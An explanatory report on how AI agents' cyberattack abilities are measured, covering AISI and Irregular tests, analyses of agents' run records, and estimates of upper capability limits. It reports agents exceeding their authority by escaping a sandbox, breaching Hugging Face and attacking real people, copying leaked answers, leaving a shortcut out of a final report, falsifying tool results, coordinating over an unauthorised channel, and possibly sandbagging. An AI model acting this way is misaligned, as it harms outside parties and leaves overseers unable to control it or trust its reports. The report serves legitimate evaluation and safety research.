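AISI also turned off a group of standard Windows protections because they didn't work properly on the simulated machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the operating system. The agents were looking for a login secret, so this could have been a serious gap, but it may have made no difference if their routes didn't depend on the secrets that Credential Guard protects. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Many real companies are at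 least that far behind, so this seems more realistic than the missing Credential Guard.

AISI describes the goal as narrow. The agents had to obtain one hash, and didn't have to find valuable data, copy it out or stay in the network afterwards. A precise goal is easier to pursue than a vague one, and an agent can tell it has finished when it has the correct hash. But somebody with administrative control of the research systems would already have done most of the work needed to steal the research.

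The simulated network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in a real company. Its size probably made it easier to explore, but the lack of users and old machines probably made it harder to attack, because intruders often get in through careless people and outdated software. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh thinks the range may be more secure than many live company networks. He also considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. This judgement is about networks weaker than Zero Energy, so it is consistent with his warning that the test doesn't show what would happen on a well-defended one.

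### How much survives the router error

In the intended design, an agent would start outside the company's protected network and have to take over an outward-facing machine to reach the internal systems. A misconfigured router in the range let agents skip this stage. They could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, and so contact the protected services and the servers that check logins directly from their starting machine. AISI's review had missed the misconfiguration.

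The agents still had no passwords. AISI calls their position "assumed compromise", security testers' term for a test that begins as though an intruder has already got in.

From the intended starting point outside the network, an agent has to break in and then gain control of the research systems. Because of the error, the runs tested only the second step. The 23 successful runs suggest that the two Astra models have a high chance of completing that step on this network. Their overall chance of success from outside could still be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on how likely they are to break in.

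The remaining results are still considerable. Starting inside the network without a password, both models gained control of the research systems on every completed run, although nobody had planted a way to do it. The advance since April also largely holds, because The Last Ones starts the agent inside the network too. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the benefit of the same faulty router but never solved the range, so the error can't have made the range easy.

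The agents arguably deserve some credit for exploiting the router error, since they had to notice the opening before they could use it. Real networks have badly configured routers too, and a test without a planted path is meant to show whether an agent will exploit a mistake that the builders missed. But one gap in one router is a poor basis for estimating how often agents would find a way into other networks. The error also means that AISI's prediction has not really had a fair test, because the institute predicted how long the range would hold as designed, and the agents never had to break through its outer barrier.

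AISI plans to isolate the network more strongly and test agents from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The inside start would measure *r* again, without the faulty router, and the outside start would measure *q* × *r*. If agents kept succeeding from inside but rarely from outside, getting in would be the main obstacle, and companies would have good reason to concentrate on their outer defences. If the inside results also fell sharply, the direct connection to the login servers must have helped the agents well beyond the first stage.

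Even with the redesign, AISI would need a human security team to find out whether an agent can finish before somebody stops it, and a working Credential Guard to find out whether it blocks the agents' routes. AISI also expects to test other companies' models, which would show whether only OpenAI's models have this ability.

### Real products without planted flaws

Every simulated network has the weakness that somebody built it to be attacked. Irregular's FrontierCyber avoids this by using 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a security objective that Irregular can verify, but no planted flaw or predefined exploit. Some require the agent to discover a new flaw, while in others it can succeed by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic configuration.

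GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted them by how hard it expected them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty predictions were not very good. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The designer of a planted path can count its steps and ask people to try it, but in an open-ended test nobody can measure the difficulty of a route that nobody has found. The levels are therefore weak evidence of how far a model has advanced, and the totals are more informative.

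The zero at the Elite level could be due to chance. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals imply that fewer than 30 challenges were Elite. An agent with a one-in-20 chance of solving each of these would have at least a 20% chance of solving none. Still, Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets.

That conclusion is compatible with the result from Zero Energy. AISI also calls that network hardened, but the word covers a wide range. Zero Energy was carefully configured, but one important group of protections was off and a router was faulty. Its many connected systems also offered several places to look for a mistake, while a single product that its makers have spent years securing may offer very few.

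GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-day flaws, which are flaws the product's makers don't yet know about. Irregular describes three in general terms. One was in a widely used open-source database, including the latest release at the time, and let an attacker with network access run code on the server. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs web programs. The test had the browser's sandbox, a protective layer, turned off, so an attacker would need a second flaw to escape it on an ordinary computer. The third let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

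These finds are better evidence of discovery than most CTF results or Sonnet 4.5's attack on the simulated Equifax network, because a model is much less likely to have remembered a new flaw in a current product. Irregular is withholding the details while vendors prepare fixes, so outsiders can't yet check the flaws or judge how hard they were to find. The firm also ran the evaluation with OpenAI, which has an interest in how people see its models.

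Irregular ran narrower tests on the same two models, and their scores were much closer on some of them. On its network attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded and Astra always did. A six-point gap on short tasks can become large over a long attack because errors accumulate, though Zero Energy may also require skills that the short tasks don't test. Someone who had read only the network attack scores would have had little warning of the results on AISI's range.

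### Success without a known route

An agent that solves a test with no planted path proves that a route existed and that the agent could find and complete it. A code audit proves at most that a route exists, and a test with a planted path shows that an agent can find a route the test's designers already knew. The Zero Energy runs and the zero-day flaws are therefore the most direct evidence that agents can succeed in ways the people responsible for a system didn't foresee.

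Failure is weaker evidence of an agent's limits when a test has no planned route. An agent that fails on The Last Ones has missed a route that is known to exist. GPT-6 Astra left 140 of the FrontierCyber challenges unsolved. Some of these may have no solution, and others may have one that the model would find with more time. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart until somebody solves the challenge.

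The Jakarta Post reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results, and AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. An agent that can barely solve Zero Energy would also get the same perfect score, 12 out of 12, as one that could solve a far harder network, and differences in time and cost are only a rough guide to which is more capable. Each run has a single goal, so it doesn't show how many other routes the agent could have found.

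This lower bound holds only under the test's conditions, which included a faulty router and no security team. At a well-defended company, a working router or an alert defender could reduce the models' success rate to a small fraction of what AISI measured. AISI says that a real attacker would first have to get in, and then avoid or outpace the people watching.

An open-ended range is also hard to reuse. AISI now has 23 records of agents reaching the goal. If it leaves the routes they used open, the next model will face a range with known routes, much like The Last Ones. If it closes them, the network will again have no known way in, and a future model could fail either because it is too weak or because no way in remains.

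## What run records and incident reports show

AISI scored each run on Zero Energy by checking whether the agent submitted the right hash. To find out how the agent got the hash, somebody has to read the record of the run, which researchers also call a trace or transcript. It lists each command the agent gave and the result. For some models, it also includes the reasoning the model wrote between commands.

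Suppose the library's IT contractor hides another password in an old backup file and gives the test to three agents. The first unpacks the right file and finds the password. The second can't open the backup folder but guesses the password, which the contractor took from a well-known tutorial. The third unpacks the right file but misspells its search term and finds nothing. The second agent scores the same as the first and higher than the third, but anyone who read the records would rank the third above the second.

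### How CTF-ABACUS judges a flag

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 tasks. The tasks came from four public sets, including InterCode and Cybench, and each attempt could cost at most $3. The models worked in D-CIPHER, a scaffold that divides a task among several agents.

The program CTF-ABACUS first combines the actions of all the agents in a run into one chronological list. A language model labels each step with a stage of a penetration test, such as gathering information or exploiting a flaw. The program then looks for the first step that successfully exploited the target and the first place the flag appeared. If the target revealed the flag after the agent had exploited it, the solution counts as genuine. If the flag appeared only in the agent's own reasoning, a person decides whether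 the agent worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

The agents recovered 1,056 flags:

| How the agent got the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| From the target, after an attack | 72.9% |
| By working it out in its reasoning, as a person confirmed | 10.9% |
| Some other way | 16.2% |

The share in the first row ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% across the four sets. It excludes the flags in the second row, although an agent that breaks a short cipher by reasoning alone has shown the skill the task was meant to test. If those flags are included, the agents earned about 84% of their flags.

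Milner and colleagues describe their method as checking for the intended exploit, but they had no reference solutions. CTF-ABACUS can therefore confirm that an agent exploited the target, but not that it used the exploit the designers intended. A solve would count as genuine even if the agent had invented a new attack.

To test the labels, security researchers judged 92 of the flags again without seeing the program's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" verdicts (apparently 72 of 77) and 86.7% of the "no attack" verdicts (apparently 13 of 15). If those error rates held for all the flags, about 50 solutions labeled genuine would be mislabeled, and about 20 of the others would be genuine. The share backed by an attack would fall from 73% to roughly 70%. Fifteen "no attack" verdicts is a very small sample, but the check suggests that the main result is close to correct.

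A keyword search on the command that first produced the flag takes less work, but it doesn't separate flags backed by an attack from unsupported ones. When Milner and colleagues tried it, the search marked 28.2% of the backed flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious. The same command can be honest analysis in one run and a lucky find in another, depending on what the agent did before it.

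Even the full record can't show whether a model was relying on memory. CTF-ABACUS attributed only 17 flags to recall or to looking up the answer, but it would also count a solve as genuine if the model remembered a published method and carried it out on the target. Milner and colleagues cite CTFusion's finding that agents solved 14.4% of the older NYU challenges but only 6.3% of those in live competitions. The older challenges may be easier, though memory is an obvious possible explanation.

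### Leaked answers, faulty tasks and ingenuity

Of the 171 unsupported flags, 151 were exposed, meaning the agent came across the flag without attacking anything. This is usually a flaw in the task, but it isn't always easy to fix, because one agent may find a flag that another never sees. On 40.3% of the 196 tasks that at least one model solved, some models used an attack and others didn't. Only five tasks exposed the flag to all six models.

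In some runs, the task is faulty and its answer has leaked. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target of one Cybench task, so it copied the flag from the organisers' published solution, which it found online. In an InterCode task, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the file it needed, but it called the challenge "well-known" and wrote down the flag anyway. The ordinary scoring counted both runs as successes, although neither agent had accessed the target.

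Other unplanned solutions take real skill. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar reviews runs by models from Anthropic and several open-weight models on 54 deliberately vulnerable web applications. Koyalwar works for ProjectDiscovery, which makes security-testing software and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The agents got no source code and no hints. Half of their solutions departed from the intended path, and "27% of them" used a different exploit. That could mean 27% of all solutions or of that half, but either way more than a tenth of the solutions used an attack other than the one the task was designed for.

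Six tasks in the same set also revealed the flag without requiring an attack, one of them to anyone who made an ordinary purchase. Making that purchase counts as much toward a success rate as inventing an attack.

An agent that takes a shortcut may have been able to succeed without it. In one of Koyalwar's runs, the agent's attack on the planned flaw was already working at the sixth turn. At the eleventh, the agent found an exposed password and used it to get the flag. Its final report described a clean solution and didn't mention the password, so the agent's own summary can't replace the run record.

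When an agent solves a task in a way the task's designers didn't plan, it is useful to ask whether the same method would work on a real system of the same kind. A different exploit would, and an exposed password might, because real companies also leave passwords exposed, but a published answer to the task wouldn't help an intruder.

When Milner and colleagues counted only the flags backed by an attack, the six models' scores fell by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. They write per cent, but their totals fit percentage points. The drops were similar across models, but the order changed enough that the old and new rankings had a correlation of only 0.60. The set of tasks made far more difference than the model. The original scores may therefore be unreliable for comparing models with similar results, and they are likely to overstate attacking skill.

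### Knowing the flaw and failing to use it

Koyalwar read 54 of the failed runs. In 46, the agent attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. It failed to find the flaw in only one.

Some of these failures look absurd to a human reader. One agent named the flaw and the right technique three times in forty turns but did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack but failed because of one badly formatted character. A third read the correct address of a machine in a file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong one.

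The figure of 46 may slightly overstate the agents' ability. The applications were small and built around common flaws, so an agent that tries every common flaw in turn will eventually try the right one. Koyalwar also sorted the failures alone, without a second reader to check the sorting.

Partial credit can show progress that a pass-or-fail score misses. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on ten CTF tasks, three times each. They scored the models on checkpoints taken from each task's published solution, such as recovering a password, getting a first foothold on the machine and gaining full control of it. In preliminary runs, no agent captured the final flag of any task, so a pass-or-fail score would have put them all at zero. On checkpoints, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 35%, the next four models 20% to 22%, and the weakest 5%.

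The agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 steps and then tended to get lost. Some got into the target as an ordinary user and looked for the flag without first getting the permissions they needed to read it. Others repeated commands that had already failed, or started over. The agents seldom saved their intermediate results, although the machine would have kept them. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that the agents could use the tools well enough but struggled to plan and to adapt after a failure.

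These figures leave out the best agents of the time. To save money, the researchers excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, the month of the study. The 60-step limit may also have stopped some runs that would have succeeded with more steps.

Language models did most of the grading here too, and their reliability varied widely. One model summarised each record and another judged the summary, so the judge couldn't give credit for evidence that the summary left out. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the verdicts with those of human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best pair of models scored 0.72. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, every judge scored below zero, including judges that did well with other models' summaries.

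Researchers disagree about where attacks usually fail. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* sorts 200 failed runs into two groups. In one, the agent picks the right attack but gets a command wrong or lacks the tool it needs. In the other, it has the tools and knowledge but commits too early to one route, or completes separate stages and can't connect them. A toolkit such as Incalmo should help a great deal with the first group and less with the second.

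In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), some agents crashed the kernel, the core of an operating system, by triggering a real flaw, but couldn't turn the crash into the kind of control the task required. But more of the failures came from code that never reached the flaw or from agents that stopped early. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) describes some agents that found the vulnerable part of a program but couldn't trace how an input would reach it.

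On the university network, ARTEMIS had nearly the opposite problem to the one Koyalwar describes. With GPT-5, it missed flaws that it could exploit once it had a hint. Much of the difference is probably due to the size of the target. A small web application has few places to look, so the flaw is easy to find but hard to exploit, whereas the university had about 8,000 machines to search.

The same score can overstate one of an agent's abilities and understate another. Suppose an agent tries 100 tasks and recovers 60 flags. If the shares found by Milner and colleagues applied, it would have carried out an attack in about 44 of those 60 tasks. If Koyalwar's share applied to the 40 failures, it would have attacked the right flaw in about 34 of them. The 60% score would then overstate how often the agent completes an attack (44%) and understate how often it picks a flaw that would work (44 + 34,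 or 78%). The two studies used different models and tasks, so these numbers are only a rough illustration.

An agent may know what to do but stop before doing it, either because it lacks the skill or because it needed better elicitation. Koyalwar tried to separate these explanations with two measurements, which differed by a factor of about five. For now, run records can show where an agent stopped more reliably than they can show why it stopped.

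### Four incidents

The agents in these tests mostly stayed inside the test environments. Incident reports describe cases where an agent did something its operators hadn't planned for, or where someone used an agent to do harm.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes a 2024 case in which OpenAI's o1-preview exploited a fault in the test set-up after a CTF task failed to start. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that attackers used the company's coding assistant for much of the work in a spying operation, though the assistant made errors. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in an internal security evaluation in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and obtained limited private data. AISI's *Incident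 Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs that same month. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

One such case is enough to refute a claim that agents can't do something. Hugging Face ran real services for customers, and the agents got in partly through previously unknown flaws. A simulated network can't provide quite that kind of evidence. AISI's most serious case is weaker evidence of ability, because the attempt failed when a person noticed it and refused to cooperate. It does show what an agent tried to do, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

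### Why an incident gives no rate

*Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, relays Anthropic's estimates that the model carried out 80% to 90% of the espionage operation and that the attackers aimed at about 30 organisations. These figures don't give a success rate. An agent could do 90% of the work and still depend on a person for the decisions that made it succeed. Anthropic could also report only what it detected on its own service, so its report doesn't show how many other groups tried the same thing and gave up.

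The 19 actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate differed by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

The 21% applies only to an unusual test. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. In others, the agent had everything it needed and misbehaved anyway, so the mistake is only part of the explanation. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

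The agents in the Hugging Face case influenced each other far more. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the channel. But of the 533 that were active on it while the attack was gathering pace, over 90% quickly joined in. Because the agents influenced each other, the 700 participants can't be counted as independent evidence of what one agent would do.

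The agents also achieved more together than alone. Some gave up their own tasks to run experiments for the others, and Wijk and colleagues judge that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the results by itself. Tests of isolated agents would not have shown this, and the break-in is weak evidence of what one agent could do alone.

### Ability, permission and human error

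The evaluation was also poorly set up. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many of those 198 were probably impossible, and the group made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel during the incident. OpenAI hadn't applied its usual safeguards, and its system for monitoring the models' reasoning wasn't running on these tests. In a later test, the company found that its production instructions and scaffold could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around them. The model's abilities would stay the same.

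So an incident report usually shows a mix of the agent's ability, actions beyond its authority, and someone's faulty configuration, as even Zero Energy did with its router. An agent evidently doesn't need great skill to exceed its authority. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues shut down the target in one run, their agent began probing other machines on the local network until they stopped it. Even the best model in that study reached barely a third of the checkpoints.

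Koyalwar saw agents turn to the test equipment mostly on tasks that had no solution, and always after deciding that the equipment was part of the challenge. That would suggest the agents were honestly confused. AISI tested this explanation after its own incident, in which Mythos 5 called the real people it was targeting "personas".

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, cut the record of the most serious run just before the attack. They then edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also included a section telling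 it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Honest confusion is a poor explanation for that. This mismatch resembles the gap between knowing and doing in the failed CTF runs, except that here the knowledge was about what the model shouldn't do. It also means an evaluator can't learn how an agent will behave by asking it. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a similar gap, though for some the result depended on how the researchers worded the question.

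Unlike the original incident, the replay let the researchers change one thing and run the same situation many times. Its weakness is that a model may notice the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment for that reason, and they suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better partly because it was aware that somebody might be testing it.

All of this work relies on the records being accurate, and in the Hugging Face case some weren't. Wijk and colleagues found tool results that the agents had falsified in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 records they examined. These were small, obvious trials, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler falsifications. Most of the records were also missing some of the agent's activity. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack,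 and they found errors in its work. Their account of the main events is well supported because they could match messages on the channel to the agents that sent them. Their account of what the agents were thinking is less certain because it relies more on passages the model chose.

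## How evaluators estimate an upper limit

One successful attempt shows that an agent can break into a test network, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the agent might succeed on the next attempt, or with a better scaffold or a larger token budget. Evaluators can't try every combination, so they can only estimate the upper limit of an agent's capability, and every method of estimating it depends on an assumption about how untried attempts would turn out.

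### What ten failures rule out

Suppose an agent fails a task ten times in a row. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. For an agent that succeeds half the time, that chance is about one in a thousand, so the evaluator can safely reject a 50% success rate. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the chance is 35%, so ten failures would not be unusual.

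By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)¹⁰ equals 0.05, which is about 26%. Ten failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of four. With more attempts the limit falls to roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts:

| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate not ruled out |
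|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

GPT-5's 30 failures on each of OpenAI's simulated networks are thus consistent with a success rate of nearly one in ten, and a better scaffold could raise that rate. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts at one task, all of them failures. That would cost about $50,000 at $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because an attacker with a private copy of the target could also try 300 times and would then have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

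The 26% is an upper limit on the agent's success rate, not a best guess. If the agent has also failed at much easier tasks, an evaluator has good reason to think its true rate is close to zero, but the ten failures alone don't justify that conclusion.

The limit also applies only to the scaffold, budget and task in the test. A library agent whose scaffold cuts off long tool results could fail 10,000 times to find a word at the end of a log. The formula would put its success rate below 0.03%, even though editing one line of the scaffold could raise it. Attempts that share a fault like this aren't independent evidence about the model.

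### Better elicitation and a second team

Evaluators can try harder to get an agent to succeed before they conclude that it can't do a task. METR (2024) published guidelines for doing this in a fixed order. The evaluator improves the agent on a set of practice tasks and then scores it on different ones, which exposes improvements that suit only the practice set. After each round, the evaluator sorts the failures into three kinds. Spurious failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that would work on every task. Real failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs are failures where fixing one task may harm performance on another, as when an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

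In the final test, the evaluator has to repair the spurious failures or count them as successes. If an agent solves 40 tasks out of 100 and 25 of its failures are spurious, it may get a score of 65, which is higher than anyone has observed. This score estimates what a moderately determined team could reach. It will be too high if some of the repaired runs would have failed later for another reason.

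The estimated upper limit can also be too low, because METR counts a failure as real if fixing it would require a tool that takes a lot of work to build. Incalmo was probably such a tool, so before it existed, an evaluator following METR's guidelines would have counted as real failures most of the attacks that Sonnet 4 later completed with it. METR called its guidelines informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

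METR also wants the evaluators to declare that they don't expect another team to improve much on their result, and ideally to have another team try. A second team can improve a result a lot, as Palisade Research did when it reworked an existing scaffold for GPT-4o. But if both teams have read the same papers and start from the same public scaffold, their agreement is weak evidence that nothing better exists.

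It isn't clear when evaluators should stop looking for improvements. METR suggests continuing until they have dealt with all the major kinds of failure, or with the five biggest if new ones keep appearing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers a stricter rule, that evaluators should put in more effort than a likely attacker would, but concludes that this is probably too conservative. It leaves open how much effort is enough, because some further improvement is always possible.

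More elicitation effort can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) warns that elicitation can overfit, so that the score reflects the test more than the model. It recommends that evaluators record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. AISI has its researchers share failed elicitation attempts as well as successful ones, partly so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

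### Extending the curve of success against budget

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This suggests that an evaluator could spend less by measuring success at several small budgets, drawing a line through the results, and extending it to a budget she can't afford to test.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of 100 attempts with 5 million tokens each, in 16% with 10 million, and in 22% with 20 million. A straight line through these results rises six percentage points each time the budget doubles and reaches 40% at 160 million tokens. But with only 100 attempts at each budget, chance could easily have shifted the slope by five points in either direction, and the error grows the further the line is extended. Even if the relation really is a straight line, the true figure at 160 million could be anywhere from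 about 20% to 60%.

The success rate can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 100%, and it may flatten much earlier for an agent that tends to get stuck. In that case, an evaluator who assumes a straight line will set the upper limit too high.

The opposite error, underestimating the limit, is more dangerous. No model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who had tested budgets of 5, 10 and 20 million would have recorded zero each time and extrapolated to zero at any budget. Counting completed steps would have given some warning, since an agent that runs out of tokens after 20 of the 32 steps is clearly making progress. But that method works only on a range where the designers planted a path, and on Zero Energy nobody knew what the steps were.

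Extending the curve also assumes that only the budget changes, so it can't predict the effect of a new scaffold that lets the agent recover from mistakes it used to repeat.

### Adding a safety margin

A safety margin allows for improvements that nobody has identified yet. The evaluator can add it to the model's score or subtract it from the score that would count as dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how a developer could argue that a model cannot do serious cyber harm, recommends the second option, a cautious threshold, to compensate for imperfect elicitation.

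It is hard to choose how large a margin to add to a measured score. METR suggests measuring how much elicitation has improved past models and using that for rough predictions. Suppose a developer considers a score of 50% dangerous and its new model scores 32%. Other people's scaffolds raised the scores of its last three models by 6, 9 and 25 points in the year after release. The average gain of 13 points would bring the new model to 45%, still below the threshold, but the largest gain would bring it to 57%. Three past models are far too few to determine which gain to use.

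Past gains may be a poor guide to future ones, because older models gained less from large token budgets than newer models do. A margin based on the older models' gains would have been too small for the models of 2026. A margin is still better than none, as long as the developer publishes its size and later checks it against what people achieved with the model. METR also recommends this check.

### Training the model to show what it can do

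A model may have an ability that prompts don't bring out. It might have learned to give mediocre answers because most of its training text was mediocre, or it might be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than it could. Evaluators can look for such an ability by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on a modest number of good examples. If its score then rises sharply, the model probably had the ability already, because a little training seldom teaches a difficult skill from scratch.

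To test whether an elicitation method works, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know about. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a particular password and badly when it didn't. The researchers then fine-tuned these locked models without the password and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Evaluators can also use locked models to test their own skill. If they can't recover an ability that was hidden on purpose, their failure to find one in an ordinary model is weak evidence that it isn't there.

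Later results for fine-tuning have been fairly encouraging. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which prompts and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but activation steering, which alters the values inside a model while it runs, could not. The 2026 paper reports that a more precise form of steering matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models answering multiple-choice questions, and recovered locked programming skills in three models built for code. Steering leaves the model's weights (its stored parameters) unchanged and can show where in the network the lock is.

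However, a password lock is artificial, and because training created it, training may remove it unusually easily. Few natural examples exist to compare it with. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from a 32-step attack. Both methods require access to the model's internals or the ability to train it, which a developer can withhold from outside testers.

Fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability the model has. The safety case template points out that the training examples may suit the model badly, or that the model may not apply what it learned to unfamiliar tasks. Nobody could have written examples of an attack on a network with no known way in. A large enough training run may also teach the model something new, in which case the result overstates what the original could do. For an open-weight model, however, the estimate should include the taught ability, because anyone can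 train the model further.

Fine-tuning misses much of what determines an agent's performance. According to the 2024 paper itself, it doesn't help estimate the gains from tools or scaffolds. A model with no hidden abilities could pass this check and still do far better in a scaffold built a month later.

### The rules on elicitation

A European Union code of practice sets out what developers of the most capable general-purpose models should do. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Developers don't have to follow the code, but those who don't must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

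The code requires elicitation that is at least "state-of-the-art" and that reduces the risks of underestimating a model and of being deceived by it. It lists most of the methods above, including fine-tuning and changes to scaffolds, tools and computing budgets. At a minimum, evaluators must match both the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage and the way people are expected to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent tools.

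The first standard partly answers the question of when to stop, but evaluators have to guess what attackers can do, since attackers don't publish their methods. A few weeks of work on prompts may be enough if the attacker is a lone amateur, but a developer would have to assume skilled staff, custom tools and a very large budget if the attacker is a government's intelligence service.

The code also requires developers to include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's abilities, which fixed tasks with planted answers don't reveal well. Developers must add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, and testers must have enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score.

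Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these requirements with what eight developers had published about their models. It records, for example, the use of a flexible token limit in cyber tests. From such a description, a reader can learn that the developer adjusted the token budget, but not whether the final budget was large enough.

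American guidance is voluntary and less specific about upper limits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, sought comments until the end of March 2026 on draft practices for automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. The International Network, which includes the United States, based its July 2026 document on the draft practices and added advice on elicitation. That document mostly excludes agents and refers people who test them to other guidance, including METR's protocol. Evaluators of agents, the most complex systems, therefore still depend heavily on methods that METR proposed in 2024 as informed guesses.

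### Rating GPT-6 Astra before knowing its ceiling

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model moves from High to Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

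In early August 2026, a few days of tests on the unreleased GPT-6 Astra gave strong results. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Before it had a firm rating, OpenAI paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its uses as an agent, including in training.

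A developer might have reason to tighten controls before it knows the upper limit of a model's capabilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that a month of stricter controls costs $10 million and would prevent all of the $1 billion in damage that the model would otherwise cause if it turned out to be Critical. To justify the controls, the developer only needs to know that the chance of the model being Critical is above 1%.

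Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is a very weak statement. Nobody could strictly have ruled out Critical ability in GPT-5.6 Sol either, since no number of failed attempts would have proved that the model lacked it. In August, the evidence for Critical ability changed. OpenAI evidently uses the phrase when a model performs well enough to make the higher rating plausible, and the company decides what counts as plausible.

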